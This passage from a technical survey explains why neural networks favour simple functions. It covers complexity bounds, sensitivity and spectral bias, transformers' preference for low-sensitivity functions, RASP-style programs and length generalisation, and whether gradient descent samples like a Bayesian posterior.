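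1. Given g and the size n of its inputs, a short program can list all the inputs, apply g to each, and tabulate how often each output x occurs. This gives every P(x).
2. From the table, the program can build a code in which x has a codeword of about −log2 P(x) bits.
3. Anyone who has g and n can therefore describe x in about −log2 P(x) bits. Writing K(x | g, n) for the length of the shortest program for x when g and n come free, we get P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | g, n)+c).
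4. If g and n have short descriptions themselves, having them for free saves little, and K(x | g, n) is close to K(x).
5. In practice a computable measure such as Lempel–Ziv complexity has to replace K. Writing this measure as K̃ and allowing for a change of scale, the bound becomes P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x)+b), where a and b depend on the map but not on x.

The first three steps work for every computable distribution and, like the codewords for the two-input neuron, don't by themselves show that simple functions are favoured. The fourth step connects the argument to simplicity, because it requires the code to come from a map that is itself easy to describe.

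Dingle and colleagues tested a map that doesn't meet this requirement. They filled a 32 × 32 table with random entries of +1 and −1, multiplied it by strings of 32 random bits, and turned each of the 32 results into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. The map is strongly biased, with fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounting for more than half of the inputs. But the common outputs are no simpler than the rare ones. Describing the table takes 1,024 bits, far more than any output, so the table's arbitrary details determine which outputs are common. The map resembles the universal machine with a million coin tosses built into it. When they instead made each row of the table by shifting the previous row along by one place, the map favoured simple outputs, but only if the first row was simple.

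They add four more conditions. The map must have many more inputs than outputs, since otherwise the probabilities can't vary much. It must also have many outputs and be nonlinear, and its outputs mustn't be mostly pseudorandom strings, like the digits of π, whose regularities Lempel–Ziv complexity misses. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that networks meet all these conditions. The description of the procedure "read the weights, fill in the architecture, evaluate every input" hardly grows with the number of input bits, while the truth table doubles in length with each extra bit.

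The bound has since had some success outside machine learning. Dingle and colleagues found that it described RNA folding and models of the body clock, financial trading and plant growth. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* extends these findings to protein structures and other dynamical systems.

### What the bound leaves open

The argument shows only that if some functions are much more likely than average, those functions must be simple. It does not show that a map is biased. A network that gave all 2^128 functions the same probability of 2^(−128) would also satisfy the inequality in step 3, since no truth table of 128 bits needs a program much longer than 128 bits. Showing that a map is biased takes an experiment or a separate proof, and certain activation functions and weight scales remove the bias.

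The proof also does not strictly apply to the seven-input experiment. In an ordinary programming language, a program that evaluates a network on every input takes hundreds of bits, more than the 128 bits of any truth table, so the fourth step fails at this size. We could pick a reference machine on which the network has a very short description, but this would mean building the network into the machine. Mingard and colleagues note that the rigorous result covers only the true K, and only when K is large. They say it is not yet fully understood why the bound works for small systems and computable measures.

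The constants a and b can also be adjusted. Dingle and colleagues estimate a by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs by the highest complexity among them, which makes the bound fall to about the average probability at the most complex output. They suggest 0 as a default for b but usually set it using a small sample of data. The slope of the line is therefore partly predicted, but its height is mostly fitted. Because the theorem holds for every universal machine, with a different constant for each, we can't infer from a network's agreement with it which machine the network resembles.

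The most important difference from Levin's theorem is the missing lower bound. A universal machine gives every simple output a high probability, but a simpler map may give some of them almost none. For instance, a threshold-free neuron cannot compute "exactly one of x1 and x2", although this function has a very short description. In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) compare two RNA structures with the same complexity score, one of which is about 560 times as likely as the other. The rarer structure needs several isolated bonds, which are hard for RNA to form. Dingle and colleagues attribute such gaps to the maps' limited computing power, since a universal machine can't have them. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* treats an abundance of simple but rare outputs as characteristic of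 simplicity bias.

The 2020 paper also shows that functions far below the upper bound have little total probability. Suppose a setting of the weights takes n bits. We can describe it by giving the function f it computes and then its position in a list of all the settings that compute f. That list has P(f) · 2^n entries, so the position takes n + log2 P(f) bits, and the whole description takes about K(f) + n + log2 P(f). Very few strings of n bits have a description much shorter than n bits, so for nearly all settings P(f) must be at least about 2^(−K(f)), which is close to the upper bound. Up to a constant factor, the functions that lie Δ or more bits below the upper bound have a total probability of at most 2^(−Δ+1), or 0.2% for Δ = 10. Dingle and colleagues checked this on the seven-input network, among other systems, and found roughly the predicted decline.

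So the function computed by a randomly drawn network will usually have a probability near the bound, but random networks may almost never compute a particular simple function that we chose in advance. The second case matters more for a learner, since the function to be learned doesn't come from drawing random weights.

### A bias that we can prove

Mingard and colleagues proved directly, without the coding theorem, that a very small network is biased. Let t be the number of input strings on which a neuron with n inputs and no threshold outputs 1. By the theorem described earlier, every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 is equally likely. This holds for any distribution of weights in which flipping the sign of a weight leaves the probability unchanged.

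When the sizes of the weights are fixed, each choice of signs gives a different t. To see why, let S be the set of inputs with positive weights, and let the total of a set of inputs be the sum of the sizes of their weights. An input string switches on a set X of inputs, and the neuron outputs 1 if the part of X inside S has a larger total than the part outside S.

Let Y be the set of inputs that belong to exactly one of X and S. To get from S to Y, we remove the part of X inside S and add the part outside it, so Y has a smaller total than S exactly when the neuron outputs 1 on X. Every set is the Y of exactly one X. So t is the number of sets with a smaller total than S, which is the position of S when we rank all the sets from smallest total to largest, starting from 0. With probability 1, no two sets have the same total, so the 2^n choices of signs give 2^n different values of t. These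 choices are equally likely, so the values of t are too.

With weights of size 1, 2 and 4, the totals of the eight sets are the whole numbers from 0 to 7, so t is the total of the positive weights. For example, if the weights are +1, −2 and +4, the positive weights total 5, and the neuron outputs 1 on five inputs (100, 001, 101, 011 and 111).

For n = 7 there are 128 possible values of t, each with probability 1/128. Only the function "always 0" has t = 0, so its probability is 1/128. If we drew a truth table uniformly at random, this function would have probability 2^(−128), so the neuron makes it 2^121 (about 2.7 × 10^36) times as likely. Seven functions have t = 1, since the neuron can output 1 on a single input only if that input has exactly one bit switched on. If the weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, these seven functions are equally likely, so each has probability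 1/896.

### Are random networks merely lopsided?

The theorem suggests that much of the bias towards low Lempel–Ziv complexity measured in the experiments could be a bias towards nearly constant functions. A truth table that consists mostly of 0s or mostly of 1s compresses well, and random neurons often produce such tables. In a uniformly drawn table of 128 bits, the number of 1s is between 47 and 81 more than 99% of the time. For the random neuron, it falls outside this range with probability 93/128, or about 73%.

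A bias of this kind would be nearly useless for learning. If P(f) depended only on the number of 1s in the truth table, all arrangements of a given number of 1s would be equally likely. A Bayesian learner with this prior would therefore make the same prediction for every input outside the training data, even if it had seen 32 inputs that give 0 and 32 that give 1, and the last bit had determined the output every time. To learn a rule like "copy the last bit", the learner must also favour some functions over others with the same number of 1s.

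Mingard and colleagues found that, among functions with the same t, simpler ones tended to be more probable. This preference is weaker and depends on how we draw the weights. For example, when a neuron has seven inputs, the seven most probable functions with t = 64 each copy one input, and these are the simplest functions with that value of t.

With three inputs, for example, a threshold-free neuron can compute six functions that have t = 4. Three of them copy one of the inputs. The other three are less simple; one outputs 1 if all three inputs are on, or if the third is off and at least one of the others is on. When t = 4, the neuron copies an input if its largest weight exceeds the other two combined in size, and otherwise computes one of the less simple functions. If the sizes of the weights are uniform between 0 and 1, the neuron copies an input exactly half the time, and all six functions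 are equally likely. If the weights come from a bell curve, which produces an unusually large weight more often, the neuron copies an input about 65% of the time, so each copying function is nearly twice as likely as each of the others.

The effect grows with the number of inputs. For five inputs, Mingard and colleagues calculate that "copy the last input" is about three times as likely as the average function with the same count if the weights are drawn uniformly, and about ten times as likely if they are drawn from a bell curve. Both factors are far smaller than the factor of 2^121 for "always 0". They conjecture that this is because a complex function imposes more conditions on the relative sizes of the weights, and so occupies a smaller region of weight space.

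We can also remove the lopsidedness by coding the inputs as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. Flipping the sign of every input then flips the sign of the neuron's sum, so a neuron without a threshold outputs 1 on exactly half of the inputs. Mingard and colleagues found that the functions this neuron computes still differed widely in probability, and that the more probable ones still had lower Lempel–Ziv complexity. This is good evidence that the preference for simple functions is more than a preference for constant ones. It also shows that changing how we code the inputs can remove most of the bias.

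For networks with hidden layers, the best evidence comes from a training experiment. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons on functions whose truth tables had equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The network made fewer mistakes on functions with low Lempel–Ziv complexity, and did better than random guessing on some of them. A preference based only on the number of 1s could not produce this difference. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the random starting weights from that of the training method.

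Adding layers mostly strengthens the less useful part of the bias. Mingard and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide ReLU networks without thresholds, an additional layer never reduces the average imbalance between 0s and 1s in a function's outputs, and usually increases it. In very deep networks, the probabilities of "always 0" and "always 1" each approach one half, leaving almost no probability for all other functions combined.

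Later work has mostly confirmed that random networks compute some functions far more often than others. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Teney and colleagues that the overwhelming majority of weight settings give functions of a complexity characteristic of the architecture. That complexity is often low, but not always.

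## Which kind of simplicity do networks favour?

Lempel–Ziv complexity is one of many measures of simplicity, and functions that score low on one measure often score low on others. A network that produces compressible truth tables may therefore do so because it favours functions that are simple in some other sense. To find out which measure its bias follows, we need functions that score low on one measure and high on another.

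### Parity divides the measures

Some measures depend on how the output responds to changes in the input. The sensitivity of a Boolean function at a given input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped alone, and the average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. For "x1 or x2", the sensitivity is 2 at 00, 1 at 01 and 10, and 0 at 11, so the average is 1.

The Fourier degree measures how many inputs interact. If we write −1 for 0 and +1 for 1, every Boolean function is a unique weighted sum of products of inputs. For example, "x1 or x2" becomes (1 + x1 + x2 − x1x2)/2. The degree is the number of inputs in the largest product, here 2. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use a standard identity that connects degree to average sensitivity. The average sensitivity is the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by the number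 of inputs in its product. In the example this is (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1. A function with low average sensitivity can still have a high degree if its products of many inputs have small coefficients.

Other measures count the parts needed to build a function. A DNF formula is an OR of ANDs, such as "(x1 and not x2) or (x2 and not x1)", and its length is the number of terms, here 2. Circuit size is the number of logic gates in the smallest circuit that computes the function, where a circuit can reuse intermediate results.

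Parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its n inputs are 1, is very simple by some of these measures and very complex by others. A short program computes it by flipping a stored bit every time it reads a 1. A circuit needs only a chain of n − 1 XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. But flipping any input bit changes the output, so the sensitivity is n for every input string. The shortest DNF formula has 2^(n−1) terms, one for each string with an odd number of 1s, because a term that left out an input would also be true of a string with an even number of 1s.

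| Measure | Always 0 | Copy one input | Parity of n inputs | Typical random function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 1s in the truth table | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | close to 1/2 |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity, for n = 7 | 7 | 21 or 28 | 91 | about 150 |
| Fourier degree | 0 | 1 | n | n |
| Average sensitivity | 0 | 1 | n | about n/2 |
| Terms in the shortest DNF | 0 | 1 | 2^(n−1) | exponentially many, but fewer than parity |
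| Gates in the smallest circuit | 0 | 0 | n − 1 | about 2^n/n |
| K, if n comes free | constant | constant plus at most about log2 n | constant | about 2^n |

Parity is nearly as simple as copying one input when measured by K or circuit size. Its average sensitivity, however, is twice that of a random function, and no function needs a longer DNF formula. Lempel–Ziv complexity places parity between these extremes for seven inputs. Parity becomes simpler relative to random functions by this measure as the number of inputs grows, because each extra input doubles the length of the truth table but adds only two words to parity's Lempel–Ziv dictionary.

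A learner that favoured short programs in an ordinary programming language should therefore do well on parity, and one that favoured low sensitivity should do badly. But a network could also fail on parity because gradient descent can't reach the function, even if the architecture favours it.

### Networks learn slow waves first

For continuous inputs, ordinary frequency takes the place of degree. We can write a function as a sum of waves, with low-frequency waves giving its broad shape and high-frequency waves its fine detail. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues found in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) that deep networks learn the low frequencies first, a tendency known as spectral bias.

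*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) explains this with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. The paper proves that the training of very wide networks splits into separate components, each of which converges at its own rate. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the smoother components are easier to learn. Suppose the error in a slow wave shrinks at a rate of 1 and the error in a fast wave at a rate of 0.01. When the error in the slow wave has fallen to 1% of its original size, the error in the fast wave is still at about 95%. If training stops then, the network has learned the broad shape but almost none of the detail.

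*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found the same bias in modern image classifiers. However, changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies near the examples of each class. So lower overall frequency does not always mean better generalisation.

Spectral bias also describes the order in which a network learns during training, so it reflects both gradient descent and the architecture. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines it as the tendency of the low-frequency part of the remaining error to shrink faster than the high-frequency part. A network could have this bias even if its prior over functions, P(f), did not favour simple functions.

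### Changing the activation function changes the bias

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of architecture from those of training by studying networks with random weights. They evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs between −1 and 1, usually in two dimensions so they could view the function as a greyscale image. Their main measure of complexity was the average frequency of the waves that make up this image, weighted by each wave's strength. They also measured the function's Lempel–Ziv complexity and the average order of the polynomials needed to describe it.

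Nearly all the networks that used ReLU as their activation function (the fixed non-linear function inside each neuron) computed simple functions, at every depth and weight size tested. In networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, the complexity of the functions rose steeply with more layers or larger weights.

The contrast comes partly from how each activation function responds to larger inputs. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output without changing the function's shape, while doubling the input to a sine function makes it oscillate twice as fast. Connections that let a layer's input bypass it lowered complexity, multiplying internal signals together raised it, and the number of neurons in each layer had no effect.

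Teney and colleagues also built an architecture with no preference among frequencies, by making its parameters the strengths of the waves. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found the network practically useless, much like the learner that initially treats all functions as equally likely.

Teney and colleagues used a task based on remainders to test whether the random network's bias persists after training. The input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by M, which was 10, 7 or 4. A smaller M makes the label change more often as the sum grows. A ReLU network fit the training data perfectly for every M, but it generalised only for M = 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once they multiplied the activation function's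 input by a suitable constant. Versions with a smaller M needed a larger constant, which also makes the untrained network more complex.

The choice of activation function therefore changes the prior and what the trained network learns. But the experiments don't show which measure of simplicity matters, because frequency, polynomial order and Lempel–Ziv complexity all varied together. Networks with some activation functions also failed on the remainder task however carefully Teney and colleagues chose the constant, so none of the three measures describes the whole bias.

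Transformers show some of these effects too. Teney and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, to generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), with new random weights for each sequence. The sequences were more compressible than random ones. Replacing the standard activation function with ReLU made them even simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex.

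### Transformers favour low sensitivity

In a transformer, each position in the input uses attention to take a weighted average of information from other positions. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a running memory. Both learned increasingly sensitive functions as they trained on bit strings with random labels. Both fitted the same data, but the transformers ended with much less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

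Hahn and Rofin explain why attention has this effect. If a position averages over n inputs, flipping one of them changes the average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to magnify this difference until it reverses the output. It can do so with very large weights or with layer normalisation, which rescales each position's internal values to a standard spread. When those values are almost equal, layer normalisation divides by a number close to zero, which greatly magnifies small differences.

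The same magnification makes the network fragile. Suppose the outputs are −1 and 1, and we change the weights slightly in a random direction. Hahn and Rofin prove that, on long enough inputs, the mean squared change in the output is at least about s/n, where s is the average sensitivity and n is the input length. This holds however small the change in the weights, provided the network is wide enough. For parity, s/n is 1, which is the mean squared error of a network that always outputs 0. For "copy the first bit", s/n is 1/n, and for majority, which outputs 1 when most inputs are 1, it is roughly 1/√n. Both go to zero as the inputs get longer, so the theorem does not imply that networks computing these functions are fragile.

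Weight settings that compute highly sensitive functions can therefore fill only a small volume of weight space, so random weights will rarely compute such functions. This happens even though exactly as many functions have high average sensitivity as low. If f has average sensitivity s, then the XOR of f with parity has average sensitivity n − s, which pairs each highly sensitive function with one of low sensitivity.

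Experiments on short inputs agree with the theorem. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. The effect of a small random change in the weights rose steadily with input length for parity, and stayed far smaller for majority and for copying the first bit. They also trained transformers on part of the truth table of random 10-bit functions, then used them to fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, especially with fewer training examples.

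The theorem covers only very long inputs and does not describe the path that training takes. Results about this limit can be misleading at ordinary lengths. The later paper *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights computes, with probability 1, a function that has zero sensitivity at some input. "Copy the first bit" has a sensitivity of 1 at every input, so transformers should be effectively unable to learn it, but they learn it easily at ordinary lengths.

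In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) extended the measurements to images and text. They added random noise to one image patch or one text token and recorded how often the trained network's answer changed.

| Training data | Transformers | Other architectures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.0014 and 0.0050 | 0.0827 to 0.3673 |
| Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing | 0.0098 | 0.0453 to 0.0559 |
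| MRPC pairs of sentences | 0.001 and 0.002 | 0.15 (LSTM) |
| QQP pairs of questions | 0.02 and 0.03 | 0.09 (LSTM) |

Noise levels differed between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable. On CIFAR-10, all the networks had similar training accuracy. One non-transformer also processed the image patch by patch but still scored 0.0829, so dividing an image into patches does not explain the transformers' low sensitivity.

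A function that depends on few inputs also tends to have low sensitivity, and Vasudeva and colleagues designed a test to separate the two properties. They trained a single layer of attention on sequences whose label could be predicted equally well from a special token that appeared only with that label or from the majority among common tokens. In the first version, the special token appeared three times and the majority was 3 to 2. Replacing one token could change the majority but couldn't remove all three special tokens, and the network learned to use the special token. In the second version, the special token appeared once and the majority was 12 to 5, so replacing one token could remove the special token but couldn't change the majority. The network then learned to use the majority, even though the special-token rule depended on fewer tokens.

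A preference for low sensitivity can also lead a transformer to the wrong function. Suppose the labels are correct, but the learner sees inputs in which some bits have been flipped at random. The function that best predicts the labels from these noisy inputs averages over the possible true inputs, so it is often less sensitive than the true function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes cases where a learner could in principle recover the true function, but transformers settled on the less sensitive one. LSTMs also failed, but because they overfitted the training data.

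### A programming language for transformers

Sensitivity is defined for functions with a fixed number of inputs, but many programs work on inputs of any length. To compare transformers with such programs, we can train the transformers on short inputs and test them on longer ones to measure length generalisation.

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues restricted it to operations they expected transformers to learn easily, and called the result RASP-L. A RASP-L program is a fixed list of steps without loops. Each step either does the same thing to every position at once or gathers information from earlier positions, as attention does. A program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't do other arithmetic on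 positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Each step needs at most one transformer layer.

Zhou and colleagues propose that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data, and they compare this idea to Solomonoff's theory. They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out shorter programs that would fail on longer inputs.

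Transformers succeed at counting, a task in which the input gives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the model has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A short RASP-L program can do this by finding the two numbers, checking the last number written, and either adding 1 or stopping. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, the transformer counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100.

On parity, transformers did no better than chance once the test inputs were five or more symbols longer than the training inputs. The usual algorithm for parity needs one step for each input bit, but RASP-L has no loops. The alternative is to add up all the bits and check whether the total is odd, but this requires exact handling of totals larger than any in training. When Zhou and colleagues had the transformer write down the running parity after each 1, with markers to help it keep its place, every model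 trained on lengths up to 40 was perfect at length 50. Each step needs only the previous result and the next 1. In Hahn and Rofin's terms, writing intermediate results also keeps the sensitivity of each step low.

Zhou and colleagues also found a case where program length predicts better than Fourier degree. The task was to output 1 only if all 20 input bits were 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, and at most one of the others was 0. The lowest-degree function that fits these data ignores the last five bits. A one-line RASP-L program checks for a 0 anywhere, and the trained transformer did the same, with 100% accuracy when the 0 was among the last five bits. However, the result doesn't distinguish program length from average sensitivity, which also favours checking all 20 bits. The AND of m bits has an average sensitivity of 2m/2^m, which is about 24 times lower for 20 bits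 than for 15.

RASP-L is the most literal example of an architecture with its own programming language, but it isn't a reference machine. It has no loops, so it cannot run every program, and no translator from an ordinary language exists. The invariance theorem therefore places no limit on how far program length in RASP-L can differ from K. Zhou and colleagues also chose the language's restrictions with transformers' behaviour in mind, and admit that some may seem contrived, so RASP-L is less independent of the networks it describes than a convincing reference machine would be.

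Changing the architecture also changes the language. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder inputs. Programs in the matching language can repeat a RASP-L step, which lets them solve parity, addition and copying. The looped transformers generalised to longer inputs better than the baselines.

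*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) doubts that a short RASP program makes a task easy to learn. A small transformer might find such a program by chance, but a large one with random weights would probably mix many computations chaotically until one proved useful.

### From a conjecture to theorems

Nobody had fully defined RASP-L, so it was hard to prove that no RASP-L program could solve a given task. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used C-RASP, a related language with a precise definition. C-RASP programs count the positions that meet a condition, add or subtract the counts, and compare them. For example, a program can test for a majority of 1s by counting the 1s and the 0s and comparing the totals. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity, even if it can use some information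 about positions.

They also proved that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs whenever a C-RASP program solves the task. Given all the correct answers up to length n/2, this learner picks a transformer that fits them and has nearly the lowest possible score for depth, precision, weight size and similar quantities. Because this score is bounded, the transformer can be carrying out only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails at some length, so after enough data only correct ones remain. Solomonoff's predictor eliminates programs in the same way, but it starts with infinitely many.

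Real transformers behaved much as this theory predicts. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages. The transformers generalised on all 13 languages for which the researchers found C-RASP programs, and failed on the other four, for which they proved that no such program exists. Circuit complexity predicted these results much less well.

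C-RASP and average sensitivity also give different predictions for one of the failures. The task is to decide whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b. Changing a symbol can affect the answer only if every symbol after it is an e, so in random strings the average sensitivity stays below 1.5 at any length. The average sensitivity of majority grows with the square root of the length, yet majority has a C-RASP program and transformers generalise well on it. So low average sensitivity cannot be the only kind of simplicity that determines what a transformer learns.

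According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), C-RASP has since become the standard formalism for such questions. A successor, C\*-RASP, has a similar guarantee. Both guarantees assume an idealised learner, and neither includes a practical estimate of how much data it needs.

This gap leads to an apparent contradiction, which *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to resolve. For every fixed k, a C-RASP program recognises the strings with an even number of a's and at most k a's. Transformers should therefore generalise to longer strings of this kind, but in experiments they fail even at k = 50.

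Zetzsche and colleagues answer that the length of the program matters as well as its existence. They study two restricted versions of C-RASP and prove that the number of training strings an ideal learner needs is at most exponential in the length of the shortest program. A program that checks whether a string has more than k a's can have a length that grows only with the number of digits in k, so the bound is polynomial in k. For the limited version of parity, the programs they construct grow with k itself, and the bound is exponential in k. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that parity needs that much data. In their experiments, though, transformers also generalised much better on the counting task than on parity.

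## Does gradient descent follow the prior of random weights?

The prior P(f) describes networks with random weights, and it helps to explain trained networks only if training also tends to produce the functions that are likely under P(f). For the single neuron with two weights, training followed the prior only loosely, and the result depended on when training stopped.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, claim that the two agree much better in realistic networks. They compare two probabilities for a fixed set S of training examples. One is the posterior over functions,

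P_B(f|S) = P(f)/P(S) if f fits every example in S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. To draw a function from this posterior, we can keep drawing random weights until a setting fits all the examples. The other probability, P_SGD(f|S), is the chance that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) ends at a network that computes f, if it starts from random weights and stops once it fits S.

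The claim is that the probability that training finds a particular function is roughly equal, on a logarithmic scale, to the probability that random weights produce it, given that they fit the data. If two functions fit the data and one has a thousand times the prior probability of the other, training should find it about a thousand times as often. The network's inductive bias would then come mainly from its architecture and the distribution of its initial weights, with gradient descent contributing little.

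### A million trained networks

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and trained on 10,000 images. Since nobody can compare two functions on every possible image, they counted two functions as the same if they gave the same labels to 100 test images. That leaves 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. They trained a million networks from different random weights, stopped each one after the first pass through the data with no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

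Drawing random weights until they fit 10,000 labels would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process. The output of a wide network is a sum of many small contributions from its last hidden layer. By the central limit theorem, the outputs on any set of images approach a joint Gaussian distribution as the width grows, and we can calculate its covariances from the architecture. Once some of the outputs are fixed, finding the distribution of the rest takes only linear algebra. Mingard and colleagues fixed the outputs on the training images near −1 or +1, drew the 100 test outputs a million times, and converted each output to 0 or 1 by its sign. This is an approximation because it treats the network as infinitely wide and requires outputs near ±1, while the definition of P_B requires only the right sign.

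The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the draws from the Gaussian process. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both samples. For these common functions the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function that fits the training data has a probability of only 10^(−30). The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

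Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, an LSTM on film reviews, and a small network on radar measurements of the upper atmosphere. The agreement also held for four common variants of SGD, and for networks trained for 64 more passes after they stopped making errors. It was weaker with cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, possibly because estimating the posterior then requires a further approximation.

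However, the 913 matching functions are not independent confirmations. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of 100 numbers, one for each image. If both methods misclassify the same images at similar rates, the probabilities of all the functions will match automatically. In effect, the experiment compares 100 error rates, most of them close to zero. The match is still evidence for the claim, since gradient descent could have tended to misclassify different images.

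The experiments are also small. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an online explanation of this work, points out that they require training a network hundreds of thousands of times, which would take far too much compute for a large model. A commenter objects to describing the preferred functions as having low Kolmogorov complexity. The objection applies to the 2020 paper because its complexity measure for images, also used by Valle Pérez and colleagues, is closer to sensitivity than to program length.

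### Where the agreement weakens

Mingard and colleagues give a heuristic reason for the agreement. Each function has a basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. If the volume of weight space that computes a function varies by many orders of magnitude from one function to another, basin sizes should roughly follow those volumes. They compare this to RNA evolution, which tends to find the structures that random sequences produce most often, well before it has had time to explore the alternatives.

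This argument implies that the agreement should weaken when the posterior is less lopsided. It did when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions common to both samples accounted for 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the trained networks. About three quarters of the trained networks computed functions that never appeared in the posterior sample. Their average test error was 13.4%, against 5.80% for the Gaussian process, so here gradient descent lost much of the benefit of the prior.

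The training settings also affect test error. With cross-entropy loss on the MNIST task, the average test error was 1.13% with 32 examples per step, 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Quadrupling the step size reduced the last figure to 2.14%. The architecture and the prior were the same in all four cases. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order because they are tiny compared with the many orders of magnitude that separate functions that generalise from functions that don't. They argue that the prior explains why large networks generalise at all, and that the optimiser explains some of the remaining differences in accuracy.

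The neural tangent kernel, an idealised model of gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps, agreed less well with the posterior than real gradient descent did. The functions it found accounted for 77.5% of the posterior sample and 65.8% of the SGD sample. It missed several functions that were fairly common in both. Mingard and colleagues could not say why, though they suspect the infinitely small steps.

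### Training by guessing

A more direct test is to train without gradients. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues did this with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a draw fits the training data. This samples exactly from the posterior. They reported that the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that don't. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that this hypothesis makes similar predictions to the claim about Bayesian sampling, and that Chiang and colleagues tested only very simple tasks.

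Guessing is practical only for tiny training sets. If every labelling were equally likely, it would take about 4 billion guesses to fit 32 examples with two classes, and about 10^600 guesses to fit 600 examples with ten classes. A bias towards the right functions reduces the number of guesses, but far too little to make guessing practical for larger training sets.

In 2024, Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with up to 32 training examples and reached the opposite conclusion. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised the networks and normalised the loss. Without these confounding factors, guessing generalised worse than gradient descent. Widening the networks helped gradient descent but not guessing. Since both methods used the same architecture, the benefit must have come from training. Peleg and Hein also found that extra depth made both methods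 worse, but they were cautious about this result, which contradicts much other evidence.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* extends the comparison to 600 examples by estimating what random guessing would find, without running it. Its networks have about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or +1. The method flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It tends to reject moves towards combinations already found to be common, so it also visits rare ones. The final estimate gives the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training data, and random guessing would almost certainly find a network with a test accuracy close to this. A single estimate took up to 645 hours. The table gives the test accuracy of the smallest network.

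| Training images | MNIST, guessing | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, guessing | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that the advantage of gradient descent generally diminishes as the data grow. This could explain why Peleg and Hein's results differ from those of a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets and found that typical weight settings often generalised as well as those found by SGD. A possible reason, described in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025), is that some solutions that generalise well fill very little of weight space when data are scarce but become relatively large as the data increase.

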